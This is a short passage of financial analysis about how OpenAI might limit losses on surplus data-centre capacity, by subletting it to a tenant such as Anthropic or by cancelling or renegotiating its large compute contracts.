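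OpenAI could sublet unwanted capacity if its contracts allow it. If it pays $10 billion a year for a data centre and finds a tenant at $7 billion, it loses $3 billion a year instead of $10 billion. How much it can recover depends on why it has spare capacity. If its customers have moved to Anthropic, then Anthropic, which was already short of compute in the third quarter, may well take the spare computers. If demand for AI has fallen everywhere, OpenAI would be looking for a tenant at the same time as all its competitors, and rents would drop.

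Canceling contracts would save OpenAI the most money, but the cancellation terms of its largest contracts are not public, and it might have to pay a penalty or negotiate an exit. A supplier would probably accept a smaller contract if OpenAI otherwise couldn't pay at all, and the supplier and its lenders would then bear part of the loss.
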